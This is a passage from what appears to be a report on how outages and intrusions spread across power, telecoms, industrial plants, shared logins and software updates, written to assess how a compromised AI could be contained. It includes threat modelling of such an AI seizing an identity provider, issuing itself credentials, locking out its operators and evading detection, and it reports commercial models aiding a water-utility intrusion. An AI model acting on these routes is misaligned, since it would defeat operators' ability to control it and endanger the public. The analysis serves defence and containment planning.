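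*From Vulnerability to Resilience*, a report by the industry association GSMA, found that disruption to Portuguese mobile service peaked six to eight hours after the power loss and differed widely between companies. At the peak, customers of MEO, which had large and widely installed battery reserves, were half as likely to have lost service as customers of NOS and one sixth as likely as customers of Digi. The Portugal News (2025) cites a study in which up to 90% of Digi's subscribers had no mobile coverage for more than 24 hours. Portugal's grid was back after about 12 hours, so their mobile outage lasted at least twice as long as the power cut. According to the study, the cause was gaps in redundancy at every level of Digi's young network, from the masts to the core.

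The disruption spread from the telephone networks to the emergency services. The Portuguese news agency Lusa (2025) cites Anacom's finding that callers on fixed lines had severe difficulty reaching the emergency number, although the number still worked wherever at least one mobile network did. The emergency services also had trouble communicating with each other. Other organisations kept the disruption from spreading to their own operations. Review Energy reports that air traffic control and airport management in Portugal remained fully operational.

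*SPARC* (2026), a study of how European internet infrastructure depends on the grid, notes that data centres in both countries switched to backup power and stayed in operation. Traffic still fell by between 33% and 70% at four major exchange points, where networks hand traffic to one another. An exchange point can have power and still lose much of its traffic if the networks and customers that use it are offline. The disruption also reached networks in Morocco and Angola that sent their traffic through Iberia.

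The cascade ended when power returned. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), had restored 99.95% of demand by seven the next morning. The grid had collapsed hours before the phone networks reached their worst point, so a rapid feedback loop between power and communications is unlikely. Communications mattered more after the collapse, and the ENTSO-E panel includes them in its recommendations on restoring a grid.

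### How long batteries, fuel and water last

Batteries caused most of the delay between the grid's collapse and the worst of the telephone outage. They are one kind of buffer, a stock or substitute that lets an organisation work for a while without its supplier. Buffers make a coupling looser, in the sense used earlier. They also explain much of the finding that most cascades stop quickly, because many faults end before the buffers run out.

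Batteries take over at once but seldom last more than a few hours at a mobile mast. Diesel generators take seconds or minutes to start and can then run for a day or several days, depending on tank size. After that they need fuel deliveries, which depend on roads, drivers and depots whose own pumps need electricity. Water companies' tanks and reservoirs often hold about a day's normal demand, although homes on high ground may lose pressure sooner. Manual operation, such as opening valves by hand, has no fixed time limit and can continue for days if a company has enough trained staff, but it may be impossible if the company has let the skill lapse.

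Long emergencies exhaust most of these buffers. During the 2024 floods in southern Brazil, power cuts lasted nearly 30 days in some places. According to *The Role of Legacy Mobile Networks in Infrastructure Resilience* (2025), mobile service was disrupted in 263 of the 497 municipalities in the state of Rio Grande do Sul. Water had also ruined equipment, so restoring power alone would not have brought every mast back into service. A single hazard can destroy both a service and its buffer, as the burst pipe in Rome did.

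Buffers cost money and may stand idle for years, so without a requirement, companies tend to buy less than the public would want. Lisboeta News' *Blackout* (2026) reports that a Portuguese parliamentary working group has recommended that the government require at least 72 hours of independent power for critical infrastructure. Most mobile masts have only two to eight hours of backup power. A 72-hour supply would have covered the 2025 blackout several times over, though not the Brazilian floods.

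### Data centres as customers and as loads

A data centre depends on the grid but is usually better protected against power cuts than the people it serves. When a data centre fails, the effects can appear in sectors with no obvious connection to it. In 2005, an explosion at an oil depot in Buncefield, north of London, badly damaged the premises of a nearby computing company. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the company's servers held admission and discharge records for several hospitals, the data of several local authorities and a payroll scheme of about £1.4 billion.

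Data centres can also disturb the grid. In July 2024 a faulty transmission line in northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, caused a series of brief dips in voltage. The data centres' protection systems switched them to backup power, as designed, which removed about 1,500 megawatts of demand from the grid within a minute or two. Frequency and voltage rose, and grid operators had to bring the voltage down. There was no blackout, but staff had to reconnect many of the data centres by hand, so demand returned more slowly than it had fallen. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, reviewed the incident.

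Power engineers had long planned for the sudden loss of a large power station, but had paid less attention to the sudden loss of a large group of customers, partly because few customers were big enough or similar enough to disconnect together. NERC has since set up a task force on large loads and issued recommendations on how utilities should study and connect them. Each data centre's response was sensible on its own, but the buffers that protected the data centres passed the disturbance back to the grid. Many buildings had similar settings, so they disconnected together in a common-cause failure.

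Power and computing therefore depend on each other, though still as supplier and customer. The owner of a data centre decides how much electricity to draw, and a large enough change can force the grid's operators to respond. This gives the owner some influence over the grid, but much less than being able to operate its equipment would.

### What an outage gives someone seeking control

In these incidents, losing a service did not give anyone else control of the organisation that lost it. But someone who controls a service can withhold it or threaten to, and may be able to do so when buffers are low or the victim is already dealing with another emergency. Withholding a service can also prevent defenders from seeing their own systems and contacting one another. This is probably the most serious problem for containment, since the Rogers engineers had great trouble regaining their network even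 though nobody was trying to keep them out.

Outages have drawbacks for an intruder too, because they draw the attention of engineers, regulators and journalists to the affected system. A compromised AI would also depend on the infrastructure it was disrupting, since it needs electricity to run and data links to send instructions. A backup generator at its data centre would not help it reach a machine whose own connection had failed. An AI that wanted to keep or extend its control would therefore often have good reason to avoid causing outages.

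The record of outages is therefore more useful for estimating how much harm containment would do than how far control would spread. It suggests that when operators cut a service, most of the harm will fall on direct customers and build over hours, as their buffers run down.

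## From office networks to the control of physical plant

The connection between a company's office computers (IT) and the systems that run its equipment (OT) can carry commands, which makes it a greater containment risk than a power supply, which can't. Companies will probably give AI systems access to email, documents and billing long before they give them access to pumps or circuit breakers. The harm a compromised AI could do from an office therefore depends heavily on what the office network connects to.

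### Why the two networks meet

Many older control systems had no connection outside the plant. Companies later connected them because office staff wanted the plant's data and engineers wanted to access the systems remotely.

A pipeline company, for example, bills its customers for the fuel its meters record. Maintenance planners need to know how many hours a pump has run. When a turbine malfunctions, the manufacturer's specialist can log in from another country within minutes, whereas a visit might take days. Some sites have no staff at all. CERT Polska, Poland's national computer emergency team, explains in its *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) that this is typical of the substations that connect wind and solar farms to the grid, which operators monitor and control remotely.

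Billing and maintenance planning only need data from the plant, while remote support needs to send commands to it, but one connection may carry both. *AI in the Breach*, an account of an intrusion published by the industrial security vendor Dragos, describes a server at a Mexican water utility that passed plant data to the office and also offered control of plant equipment. Such a server can carry commands into the plant even if the utility mainly uses it for reports.

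In *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recommends hardware that physically limits data to one direction where staff only need to watch a process, because an intruder may be able to change a "read only" setting in software. CISA also advises against permanent connections for suppliers. Instead, the plant's own operators should open remote access when someone needs it and close it afterwards.

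Many companies fall short of this. Help Net Security's *OT teams are losing the time advantage against industrial threat actors* describes remote-access equipment that often sits so close to production networks that an office intrusion can disrupt the plant with little resistance. The boundary between office and plant can also be hard to place. An engineer's workstation may run Windows like any office computer and still be able to reprogram the plant's controllers. In its review of the previous year, Dragos (2026) complains that companies class such machines as IT and then record intrusions into them as "IT only". Dragos has a commercial interest in finding plant intrusions, but the point is plausible, so reports that an intrusion stopped at the office deserve some caution.

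### From access to a chosen physical effect

Someone who reaches a plant network can often switch things off or break them. Producing a particular effect, such as overfilling one tank or damaging one turbine, is much harder.

Part of the difficulty for an intruder is knowing what the equipment does. A controller typically represents the plant as a set of numbered inputs and outputs. One may be a valve position and the next a temperature, and the numbers alone don't show which is which. That information is in engineering drawings, configuration files and the memories of staff. Two water treatment works may use identical controllers for different jobs. An intruder also has to know how the process behaves, since closing a valve may have no effect for hours if the tank beyond it is full. This is presumably why one of the groups that Dragos tracks steals network diagrams, alarm data and process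 information from industrial companies.

Many hazardous plants also have a separate safety system, with its own sensors and controllers, which shuts the process down when a pressure, temperature or speed passes its limit. Some protection is purely mechanical, such as a relief valve that opens when the pressure is high enough, whatever the computers are doing. With these in place, a harmful command is more likely to end in a shutdown than an explosion. But an intruder who wants only an outage could try to provoke a shutdown.

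The separation is not always complete. In 2017, intruders at a Saudi petrochemical plant got into the safety controllers. The controllers went into their safe state and stopped the plant, and the investigation that followed uncovered the intrusion. CERT Polska describes two cases in 2025 in which intruders disabled the relays that protect electrical equipment from faults. If engineers can reach a safety device over the network for maintenance, an intruder may be able to reach it too.

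Human operators are another obstacle, because they can notice that a pump has stopped when the screen shows it running, and they may be able to take over at the machine itself. CISA advises companies to prepare plans for safe operation or shutdown that assume the control system is "actively working counter to the safe operation of the process". CISA had human attackers in mind, but the advice applies equally to a plant whose AI controller is acting against its operators.

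These protections vary a lot from site to site. A refinery may have all of them, while an unmanned substation has nobody present to notice anything.

### Who could command the equipment

Intruders have sometimes taken control of plant equipment without interrupting service, and at least one company lost service even though no one is known to have controlled its equipment.

| Case | Command of plant equipment | Effect on service | What limited the harm |
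|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Yes, at three electricity distributors | About 225,000 customers lost power | Crews restored supply by hand |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | None reported | The company stopped its own pipeline | Restart after several days |
| US infrastructure, advisory of 2024 | One confirmed move to a control system | None reported | The intruders did not act |
| Polish wind and solar farms, 2025 | Yes, at about 30 sites | Operators lost remote control; generation continued | Farms kept running without the remote link |
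| Large Polish heat plant, 2025 | None reported | None | Security software blocked the attack |
| Smaller Polish heat plant, 2025 | Yes | A turbine stopped briefly; no customer lost heat | Staff reloaded saved programs |
| Monterrey water utility, 2026 | None found | None reported | A login held |

### Ukraine and Colonial Pipeline

On 23 December 2015, intruders opened circuit breakers at three regional electricity distributors in Ukraine within about half an hour. They operated the breakers manually through remote-access connections, much as the companies' own staff might have done. The companies believe the intruders had obtained valid logins beforehand. CISA's account rests mainly on interviews because the US team that visited Ukraine could not examine the technical evidence independently.

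Crews went to the substations and switched the power back on by hand, which took up to about six hours. The three companies took much longer to recover their control systems because the intruders had also damaged computers and communications equipment. Two months later, all three were still working under constraints.

The same investigation found intruders at three other organisations, some of them in other sectors, where operations continued normally. CISA does not describe the intruders using one organisation to gain control of another. They seem to have prepared for each company separately, and CISA considers it likely that they studied the companies' networks extensively.

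Colonial Pipeline carries fuel to much of the US East Coast. In May 2021, criminals put ransomware, which locks up data until the victim pays, on the company's office network. A few days later, CISA and the FBI reported in *Darkside Ransomware* (2021) that they had no indication the attack had directly affected the control network. Chief executive Joseph Blount told the Senate in June that there was still no evidence of this, according to CBS News.

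The company itself shut down the pipeline. Oil & Gas Journal's *Senators query Colonial Pipeline CEO about cyberattack shutdown* quotes Blount's written testimony that a supervisor halted operations to keep the malware out of the control network, "if it had not already" spread there. Evidently the supervisor could not tell whether it had. Some press reports gave another reason, that the company could not bill for fuel while its office systems were down. In either case, the intrusion led to petrol shortages at filling stations across the south-eastern United States, although it gave nobody control of the pipeline.

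Colonial ran some sections by hand, but many of the workers who knew how had been retiring. Its executives decided it would be quicker to pay the ransom and restart the computerised controls. The Ukrainian distributors were much better placed, because they still had the staff and equipment to work without their computers.

Colonial might have kept pumping if it could have shown quickly that its control network was clean. According to Dragos, companies with a comprehensive view of their plant networks contained ransomware there in an average of 5 days, compared with an industry-wide average of 42 days. Dragos sells the monitoring that provides this view, and companies that buy it are probably better prepared in other ways, so monitoring may not account for the whole difference.

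### Poland, December 2025

The attacks on Poland's energy sector came on 29 December 2025, during snowstorms and low temperatures. CERT Polska compares them to arson because the intruders' only aim was destruction. At the wind and solar farms, the intruders damaged the equipment that operators of the regional distribution grids use to monitor and control each site.

The farms kept generating because they did not need constant instructions. CERT Polska believes that the intruders had enough access to interrupt generation, but that even losing all 30 sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid at the time. Losing more sites, or losing the same number on a grid with less power to spare, might have worse effects.

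Distribution operators in Poland typically require a site's control messages to pass over a serial link, which is older and simpler than an ordinary computer network. CERT Polska says this makes an intruder at a wind farm less likely to get directly into the operator's network. The coupling between the farms and the operator was therefore narrow, and the report describes no spread of control into the operator's systems.

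Intruders had been inside the large heat plant's network for months and had gained accounts that let them move freely through the company's systems. When they tried to wipe its computers, security software detected and blocked the attempt. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* cites a minister's statement that the attacks came "very close" to causing a blackout for almost 500,000 people. This seems too strong if it refers to electricity, since the attacks did not affect the grid's stability and the figure is close to the number of the large plant's heat customers.

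The most important Polish case of the spread of control became public only in August 2026, in CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*. Intruders stopped a steam turbine and a water treatment system at a smaller plant that heats the homes of about 50,000 people. They got in through a private mobile data network that a distribution operator used to communicate with energy sites. According to The Record, the heat plant had no direct relationship with the other site involved, except that both were on this network.

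A map of service dependencies would not show this coupling, just as it would not show a shared administrator account. The network was meant to connect each site with the operator, but its configuration also let the sites' devices contact one another. CERT Polska found this arrangement was common in Poland and believes it is widespread abroad. It advises plants to trust a private network outside their control no more than they trust the internet.

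Staff at the plant began resetting the affected controllers and reloading saved copies of their programs while the intruders were still connected. No customer lost heat or electricity. Because maintenance was under way that day, the staff assumed that a contractor had made a mistake, and reported the event only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because it knew of the other attacks, and took more than three months to work out what had happened. Good operators can evidently restore a process without realising that an intruder has controlled it.

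### Years of quiet access in the United States

Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that US agencies attribute to the Chinese state, has mostly waited inside the networks it has broken into. In CISA's February 2024 advisory, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, the agencies report finding the group in the office networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations. It had kept its access to some of these networks for at least five years.

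The advisory describes one confirmed case in which the group had moved to a control system and could have reached a second. At some other organisations it could have reached plant systems. It used this access for little besides studying its surroundings and renewing its stolen logins. The agencies conclude with high confidence that it was preparing to disrupt physical operations in a crisis or war. They infer this from the group's behaviour, but the inference is reasonable because a spy would normally be expected to take more information.

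The group is still active. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that Black Lotus Labs, the research arm of the telecommunications company Lumen, has notified hundreds of victims, including water, energy and transport organisations, since it began tracking the group's current methods. The group hides behind hijacked devices and can assemble a new chain of them in under two minutes, so removing individual devices does little to end its access. The number of victims does not show how many plants the group could control, because most of the confirmed intrusions in the 2024 advisory were into office networks.

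Prolonged access gives an intruder time to learn how a particular site works. Dragos reports that in 2025 a group that overlaps with Volt Typhoon collected configuration files and alarm data and studied which conditions would shut down a process.

### Monterrey, January 2026

Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown intruder broke into several public bodies, including the water and drainage utility for the Monterrey area of Mexico. The security company Gambit recovered a large collection of the intruder's material, and Dragos analysed more than 350 items from it, most of them AI-written scripts. Two commercial AI systems did much of the technical work. OpenAI's GPT models processed the stolen data, while Anthropic's Claude helped plan the intrusion and wrote and revised the tools.

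The intruder had shown no previous interest in plant equipment and no real knowledge of it. The intruder told Claude to survey the office network but did not ask it to look for plant systems. During the survey, Claude singled out the server that connected the office to the plant and assessed it as an important target. An automated attempt to log in followed but failed, and Dragos found no further evidence that the intruder had reached the plant.

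An ordinary access control stopped the intruder. If it had failed, the intruder would have reached a server that could control equipment, but would still have had to work out what the equipment did. Dragos argues that companies can no longer rely on prevention alone and also need to detect intruders inside their plant networks. Dragos profits from this advice, but the case supports it, since the utility's safety seems to have depended on one login where the two networks met.

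Neither model was a compromised AI in the sense used here, because both were carrying out their user's requests. But a compromised AI with similar abilities could also recognise a connection to the plant that nobody had told it about. Leaving plant systems out of an AI's instructions is therefore a weak safeguard if the AI can still reach them.

### Does an intruder have to learn each plant afresh?

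If plants differ enough, controlling one does little to help an intruder control the next, so control should spread slowly even where the networks connect. Good evidence from 2026 supports this. Intruders studied the smaller Polish heat plant for 11 days before they acted, and some of their attempts to reach equipment still failed, which CERT Polska attributes mainly to incomplete preparation. The group overlapping with Volt Typhoon studied shutdown conditions at particular sites, which it would hardly need to do if general knowledge were enough. Dragos also concluded from its investigations up to the spring that AI had given attackers no new abilities specific to plant systems, and it had not seen AI disrupt infrastructure on its own.

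The opposite view is that the differences between plants mattered mainly because few people could understand them. Experts interviewed for *How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) say that the need for expertise and effort used to discourage attackers, and that AI is dramatically lowering this barrier. WaterISAC, the US water sector's information-sharing body, draws a similar lesson from Monterrey in its notice *AI-Assisted Water Utility Intrusion Underscores Growing OT Exposure Risk* (2026). There, someone with no demonstrated knowledge of plant systems found and pursued a way towards them within hours of entering the office network.

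Tests later in the year support the same conclusion. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) reports that Claude could help attackers plan attacks on a type of controller that water utilities use. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) reports that in October, AI agents in an isolated laboratory found their way around unfamiliar plant systems and moved physical equipment. A laboratory lacks some of the obstacles of a working plant, including operators who may intervene. But these tests are a better guide to what current AI can do than the Monterrey intrusion, which used the models available last winter.

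Common equipment weakens the protection further. At the Polish wind and solar farms, the intruders repeatedly met the same few types of device, and they partly automated the damage. Shared passwords may also have helped them. CERT Polska notes that companies in the industry commonly reuse accounts and passwords across sites. Where an operator's computer had a different administrator password from the usual one, the intruders tried to break it, failed, and left the computer undamaged. The different password protected that machine even though it had nothing to do with how the plant worked.

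Much of the disagreement goes away once the intended effect is specified. An attacker who wants to disable a controller mainly needs to know about that model, and can reuse the knowledge wherever the model is installed. Making a plant do something specific and dangerous requires understanding the process that the controller is part of. The damage to the Polish farms was of the first type. Differences between plants therefore seem to protect fairly well against precise control but much less against widespread disabling, which may be harmful enough if it leaves the public without water.

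AI probably narrows this gap by making process knowledge easier to acquire. The gap could be narrowest for a compromised AI that a utility installed itself. An outside intruder has to find and steal the drawings, alarm lists and maintenance records. An AI that helps engineers plan repairs may need to read these documents for its job, and would then have the site-specific knowledge from the start.

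However, knowledge does not provide access. The AI in Monterrey correctly identified the server but still could not log in. A better understanding of a plant also does not let anyone control a mechanical relief valve over a network or stop a crew from closing a breaker by hand.

Attackers' use of AI is clearly increasing. *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (Skinner, 2026) reports an FBI warning on 5 December about AI-enabled campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. The warning concerns breaches of computer systems and theft of data, and the article mentions no physical effects at any plant. So far, the evidence that AI can handle unfamiliar plant equipment comes from laboratories. The evidence that control can spread between working sites comes from Poland, where the sites shared a network and possibly passwords.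 Utilities can address shared networks and passwords without first knowing how well AI can handle their equipment.

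## Shared logins and machine credentials

Intruders reached the smaller Polish heat plant through a network it shared with other sites. Organisations that share no network can still be linked if their computers accept logins from the same provider, or if they have given the same supplier access to their data.

### How one login opens many systems

Many organisations no longer keep a separate list of passwords for each system. They use an identity provider, a service that checks who someone is and vouches for them to other systems. Some run their own, while others rely on a cloud company such as Microsoft or Google. A typical login has four steps:

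1. An employee opens the billing system, which redirects them to the identity provider.
2. The provider checks the employee's password and usually a second proof, such as a code on a phone.
3. The provider issues a token, a short digital record of who the employee is, what they may use and when the record expires. It signs the token with a signing key, a secret number that only the provider should hold.
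4. The billing system checks the signature and lets the employee in.

Software logs in much the same way, with a machine credential in place of the password. The billing system often accepts a correctly signed token without checking with the provider. Anyone who copies an ordinary token can therefore use it until it expires, and a copy of the signing key lets them make new tokens for every account the key covers.

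A delegated permission allows one program to use another on a customer's behalf. For example, a company might let a sales tool read customer records that the company keeps with a different cloud service. The usual standard for this is OAuth, which gives an outside application access without sharing a password, according to a *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms. The tool's supplier stores a token for each customer. It often also stores a refresh token, which it can use to get new tokens without any action by the customer, so the permission can last for years.

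Shared credentials can give an intruder access directly, without any equipment failing. Unlike someone who only controls a telephone network, an intruder with a valid token already has what the recipient checks for. Company and sector boundaries make no difference, because a hospital and a power company that use the same login provider check its signature in the same way.

### One signing key, 2023

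The best-documented failure of a central login is the 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board, a panel of US officials and private-sector experts, gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft.

A hacking group that the board links to the Chinese government had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in how Exchange Online checked tokens made it work for business and government accounts too. The group could get into "essentially any Exchange Online account anywhere in the world".

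The group used the key to enter mailboxes at 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary and the US ambassador to China, and the group copied about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. These numbers were limited much more by what the group wanted to read than by what the key could open. An intruder who wanted to affect as many organisations as possible could have entered many more.

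The State Department discovered the intrusion on 15 June 2023, a month after the first known access. Its staff had written their own alert, using a log of mailbox access that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. The alert had produced false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but they investigated. The Commerce Department did not have the licence, so when Microsoft told it about the intrusion, it could not use its own records to see what had happened. Microsoft had not noticed the theft of the key or the forged tokens.

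Microsoft invalidated the key on 24 June, eight days after the State Department contacted it. It also had to clear key-derived data stored in its other systems. The group almost immediately tried to get back into the same mailboxes by deceiving their owners, which Microsoft took as a sign that the key no longer worked.

A key from 2016 was still valid in 2023 because Microsoft had stopped replacing keys of this type. Its staff had replaced them by hand until 2021, but stopped after the process contributed to a major cloud outage, and they had no automatic alert for old keys. Stopping the replacements was a precaution against loss of service, but it made it easier for control to spread, as adding a second remote-access link can.

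The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. Microsoft still did not know how the group had obtained the key, so it could not rule out the theft of other keys.

The board's 25 recommendations included urging cloud providers to replace signing keys automatically and often, perhaps every month, and to keep them in isolated systems. It also recommended that providers record the tokens they issue, tie each token to a session so that copies don't work elsewhere, and give customers basic access logs at no extra charge. It further proposed separate keys for separate customers, which is probably the most valuable measure for containment because a stolen key would then expose only one customer, even if nobody noticed the theft.

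### Stored permissions, 2025 and 2026

A supplier can hold access to hundreds of organisations without running a login service. Drift, an AI chat tool from the company Salesloft, turned conversations with website visitors into sales leads. Many customers had given Drift permission to use their sales records in Salesforce, a cloud service. In August 2025, intruders used the tokens Drift stored for this access to copy those records. The news site CyberScoop quotes a Google researcher who knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations.

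*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) dates the thefts from 8 August to at least 18 August. On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens without needing each customer to act, and Salesforce removed the application from its marketplace.

By 28 August, Google had found that the intruders had also used Drift's permissions to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. It revoked the tokens that gave this access, switched off Drift's connection to Workspace and advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift, or connected to it, as potentially compromised. On 1 September, the news site Krebs on Security reported that many companies were still racing to invalidate stolen credentials. They may also have had to replace passwords and keys that appeared in the copied records,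 because Larsen and colleagues think the intruders were mainly looking for these.

The intruders were in Salesloft's development platform between March and June, according to *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*, a client note from the law firm McDermott Will & Schulte. If they took the tokens then, a one-month expiry with no renewal would have made the tokens useless by August.

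A similar incident in June 2026 involved Klue, a Canadian company whose software helps sales staff study competitors. NHI Mgmt Group, which trains companies to manage machine credentials, traces the breach to a credential that Klue gave another company in 2022 for a limited trial. Nobody revoked it when the trial ended. An intruder used it to obtain the permissions that Klue stored for its customers, and copied those customers' sales records.

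More than a dozen organisations have confirmed that the incident affected them, according to FINRA. Klue has not published a total, and the only source for a figure of 195 is an extortion group. Several of the victims are cybersecurity companies, so customers' own expertise evidently did little to protect them from a supplier's forgotten credential.

Salesforce noticed the activity and alerted Klue on 12 June, the day after it began. Klue's *CrowdStrike Investigation Summary*, which reports the findings of an outside security company, says that Klue disabled the affected systems and replaced the credentials that morning. Customers lost data despite this quick response. Revoking credentials prevents further access, but it can't undo the copying of data or a harmful command that a machine has already carried out.

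Microsoft (2026) reviewed these and related incidents and found signs of the same methods in retail, education, manufacturing and other industries. The intruders did not need a flaw in Salesforce, and sign-in checks often showed little because the tokens were genuine. AI services have the same problem. In October, a breach at OpenCode, an AI coding tool, may have exposed 1.4% of its users' keys for services such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, according to The Hacker News' *OpenCode Console Breach May Have Exposed OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google API Keys* (2026).

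The intruders in the Exchange Online, Drift and Klue incidents took information and are not reported to have controlled physical equipment. The incidents are therefore good evidence of how many organisations one credential can expose, but not of how much physical harm could follow. Still, a system that accepts commands checks tokens in much the same way as one that only supplies records. If a utility gave a maintenance company a token that allowed it to change settings at a plant, someone who stole the token could change them too.

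### What limits the spread

Most useful precautions limit either what a stolen credential can do or how long it works. Each has a weakness that another has to cover.

| Precaution | What it limits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Short-lived credentials | How long a stolen copy works | An intruder may be able to renew it or make new ones |
| Narrow permissions | What a stolen credential can do | Some suppliers need broad access for their work |
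| Separate administrator accounts | What an intruder gains from an everyday login | One signing key may cover both accounts |
| Hardware-held keys | Copying of the key | An intruder may still get the device to sign something |
| Fast revocation | How long an intruder keeps access | Somebody has to notice the intrusion first |

A short lifetime helps only if it applies to the most powerful credential involved. Making a token expire in an hour does little to stop someone who has the refresh token, and nothing to stop someone who has the signing key. Replacing signing keys every month would have made the 2016 key useless years before the Exchange Online intrusion.

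Narrow permissions limited the intruders' access to email in the Drift incident. Google says they could reach only the accounts that customers had specifically connected to Drift. The Salesforce permissions, however, were broad enough for them to export large volumes of data.

Administrators can also have two accounts, one for email and ordinary work and another for changing how systems are set up. A stolen everyday login then doesn't give administrative powers. At one of the Polish energy sites, a different administrator password protected a computer in a similar way. But if both accounts depend on the same identity provider, a forged token could open either, so the most sensitive systems need a login that doesn't depend on that provider.

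Special hardware can sign tokens without releasing the key, which makes the key much harder to steal. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends such devices where feasible, but accepts that conventional devices may not be able to handle the scale of some cloud services.

Revocation can be slow for technical as well as human reasons. A system that checks only a token's signature may keep accepting the token until it expires, even after the provider has cancelled it. Google has reworked its login system to rely as much as possible on tokens that it records in a database when it issues them. A forged token has no entry there, so Google can reject it even if the signature is correct. However, the board notes that outside services that rely on a cloud provider's login cannot use this check. It is therefore unavailable in many cases where a login crosses between companies.

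How long the intruders kept their access depended heavily on detection. The time from the first known misuse to revocation was about six weeks for Exchange Online, 12 days for Drift's Salesforce tokens and one day for Klue. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, and the Exchange Online intruders were spies who had good reason to be quiet, while the other two cases involved bulk copying that was easier to spot. A compromised AI that used its credentials sparingly might be closer to the Exchange Online case.

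### How common the precautions are

The board spoke to all the major US cloud providers and found that every practice it recommended for login systems was in use at one or more of them. Amazon's cloud service gives each customer unique keys and requires each request to carry a signature that authorises only that action. Oracle requires every customer to have its own pair of keys. Microsoft, whose products had more than a billion customers, lacked several of these protections in 2023.

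There is less evidence about other companies. Microsoft reports that organisations often connect an application for temporary use and rarely remove it, so it keeps its permissions. Microsoft sells a product that finds such applications and gives no figure for how many there are, but the forgotten credential at Klue fits its description. Klue did not block that type of credential or switch to ones that expire automatically until after the breach.

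Incidents are also a biased sample, because companies that withdraw old credentials promptly have fewer incidents to report. The board asked CISA to check each year which practices the major cloud providers follow and to publish the results. That would help, but it would not show what water and power companies do with the permissions they have granted.

### Better security, larger failures

Giving every system its own passwords would remove the shared signing key, but people reuse passwords, as CERT Polska found in the energy industry, and when an employee leaves, somebody has to remember every system where they had an account. With a central login, an organisation can require a second proof of identity everywhere, close an account once and see most logins in one place. A large login provider can also afford far more security staff than a small water company.

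The Drift and Klue incidents partly support centralisation, even though they involved shared access. Salesforce could help cut off Drift for all its customers at once and spot the misuse of Klue's permissions within a day. If hundreds of companies had each given Drift a separate password, each company would have had to discover the theft and change its own password.

Central login concentrates risk in one provider, which probably makes small breaches rarer but the largest possible breach much bigger. That trade-off is good for most individual companies, which are far more likely to suffer from a reused password than from the theft of a provider's signing key. It is less clearly good for society. If a power company, a telephone company and a hospital all use one provider, a single stolen key could expose all three on the same day. None of them would necessarily identify this common-cause failure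 in its own risk assessment.

Relying on one login for everything can also make a compromised AI harder to contain. If the AI holds only an ordinary token or a delegated permission, its operators can withdraw that access with fairly little disruption, provided they know about it. If it controls the identity provider, it could issue itself new credentials and cancel the accounts of the people trying to remove it. Shutting down the provider would lock out legitimate staff at every organisation that uses it, while some tokens already issued would keep working.

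Operators can reduce this danger by giving plant equipment its own login system and keeping a few emergency administrator accounts that do not depend on the usual provider. A forged office token would not work on either. But emergency accounts are powerful and rarely used, like the credential that Klue forgot, so someone has to be responsible for protecting and testing them, and for withdrawing them when they are no longer needed.

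## Software updates, suppliers and remote management

Someone who steals a login can use it only where organisations accept it, and only for what it allows. The supplier of a program that updates itself can often do more, because its customers' computers will run almost anything it sends them. The same supplier may well serve both a small water company and a large bank.

### A standing right to run code

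Most self-updating programs work in roughly this way:

1. The program regularly contacts the supplier's server to look for a new version.
2. It downloads the new version and checks the supplier's digital signature, which works much like the signature on a login token.
3. If the signature is valid, the program installs the new version, often with full administrator rights.

Customers usually agree to automatic updates once, when they first install a program, and in effect give the supplier a standing right to run code on their machines. This is sensible for most customers, since intruders regularly exploit old software and few people would install every fix promptly by hand.

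Remote management tools give a similar right more openly. A small program on each computer accepts commands from a central server, which lets an administrator install software on thousands of machines at once. The server is a management plane, so whoever controls it can command all of those machines. Many of these tools belong to managed service providers, companies that look after the computers of smaller businesses.

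Suppliers and customers have three main ways of limiting these rights. The first is signing, which lets a customer's computer reject a forged update. It works well against someone pretending to be the supplier, but not against someone who gets into the supplier's systems and alters the update before it is signed. In August 2026 intruders published an altered version of a widely used piece of code through its developer's normal release process. OSV's *MAL-2026-11524* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, notes that the altered version carried a valid signed record of how the developer's system had built it. The record was accurate, but it did not show that the code used in the build was safe.

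In a staged release, the supplier sends an update to a small group of machines, watches for problems and then moves on to larger groups. This is a good way to catch an update that crashes computers, but it is much less likely to catch one that quietly gives somebody access, because the first machines will appear to work normally.

Customers can also insist on approving updates themselves. They can then test whether an update disrupts their work, though few could find a hidden function in another company's program. Holding an update back still helps because someone else may find the problem first, but it also delays security fixes. Utilities tend to accept this delay for plant controllers, which they often update only during planned maintenance. A harmful update would therefore probably reach their office computers well before it reached the controllers.

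### Four failures compared

Three of the best-known failures of these channels were attacks and one was an accident.

| Incident | Reach | Sectors affected | Control or outage | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya, 2017 | Organisations in dozens of countries | Government, banking, energy, shipping, medicines | Hostile code ran, but only to cause an outage | Victims disconnected and rebuilt their computers |
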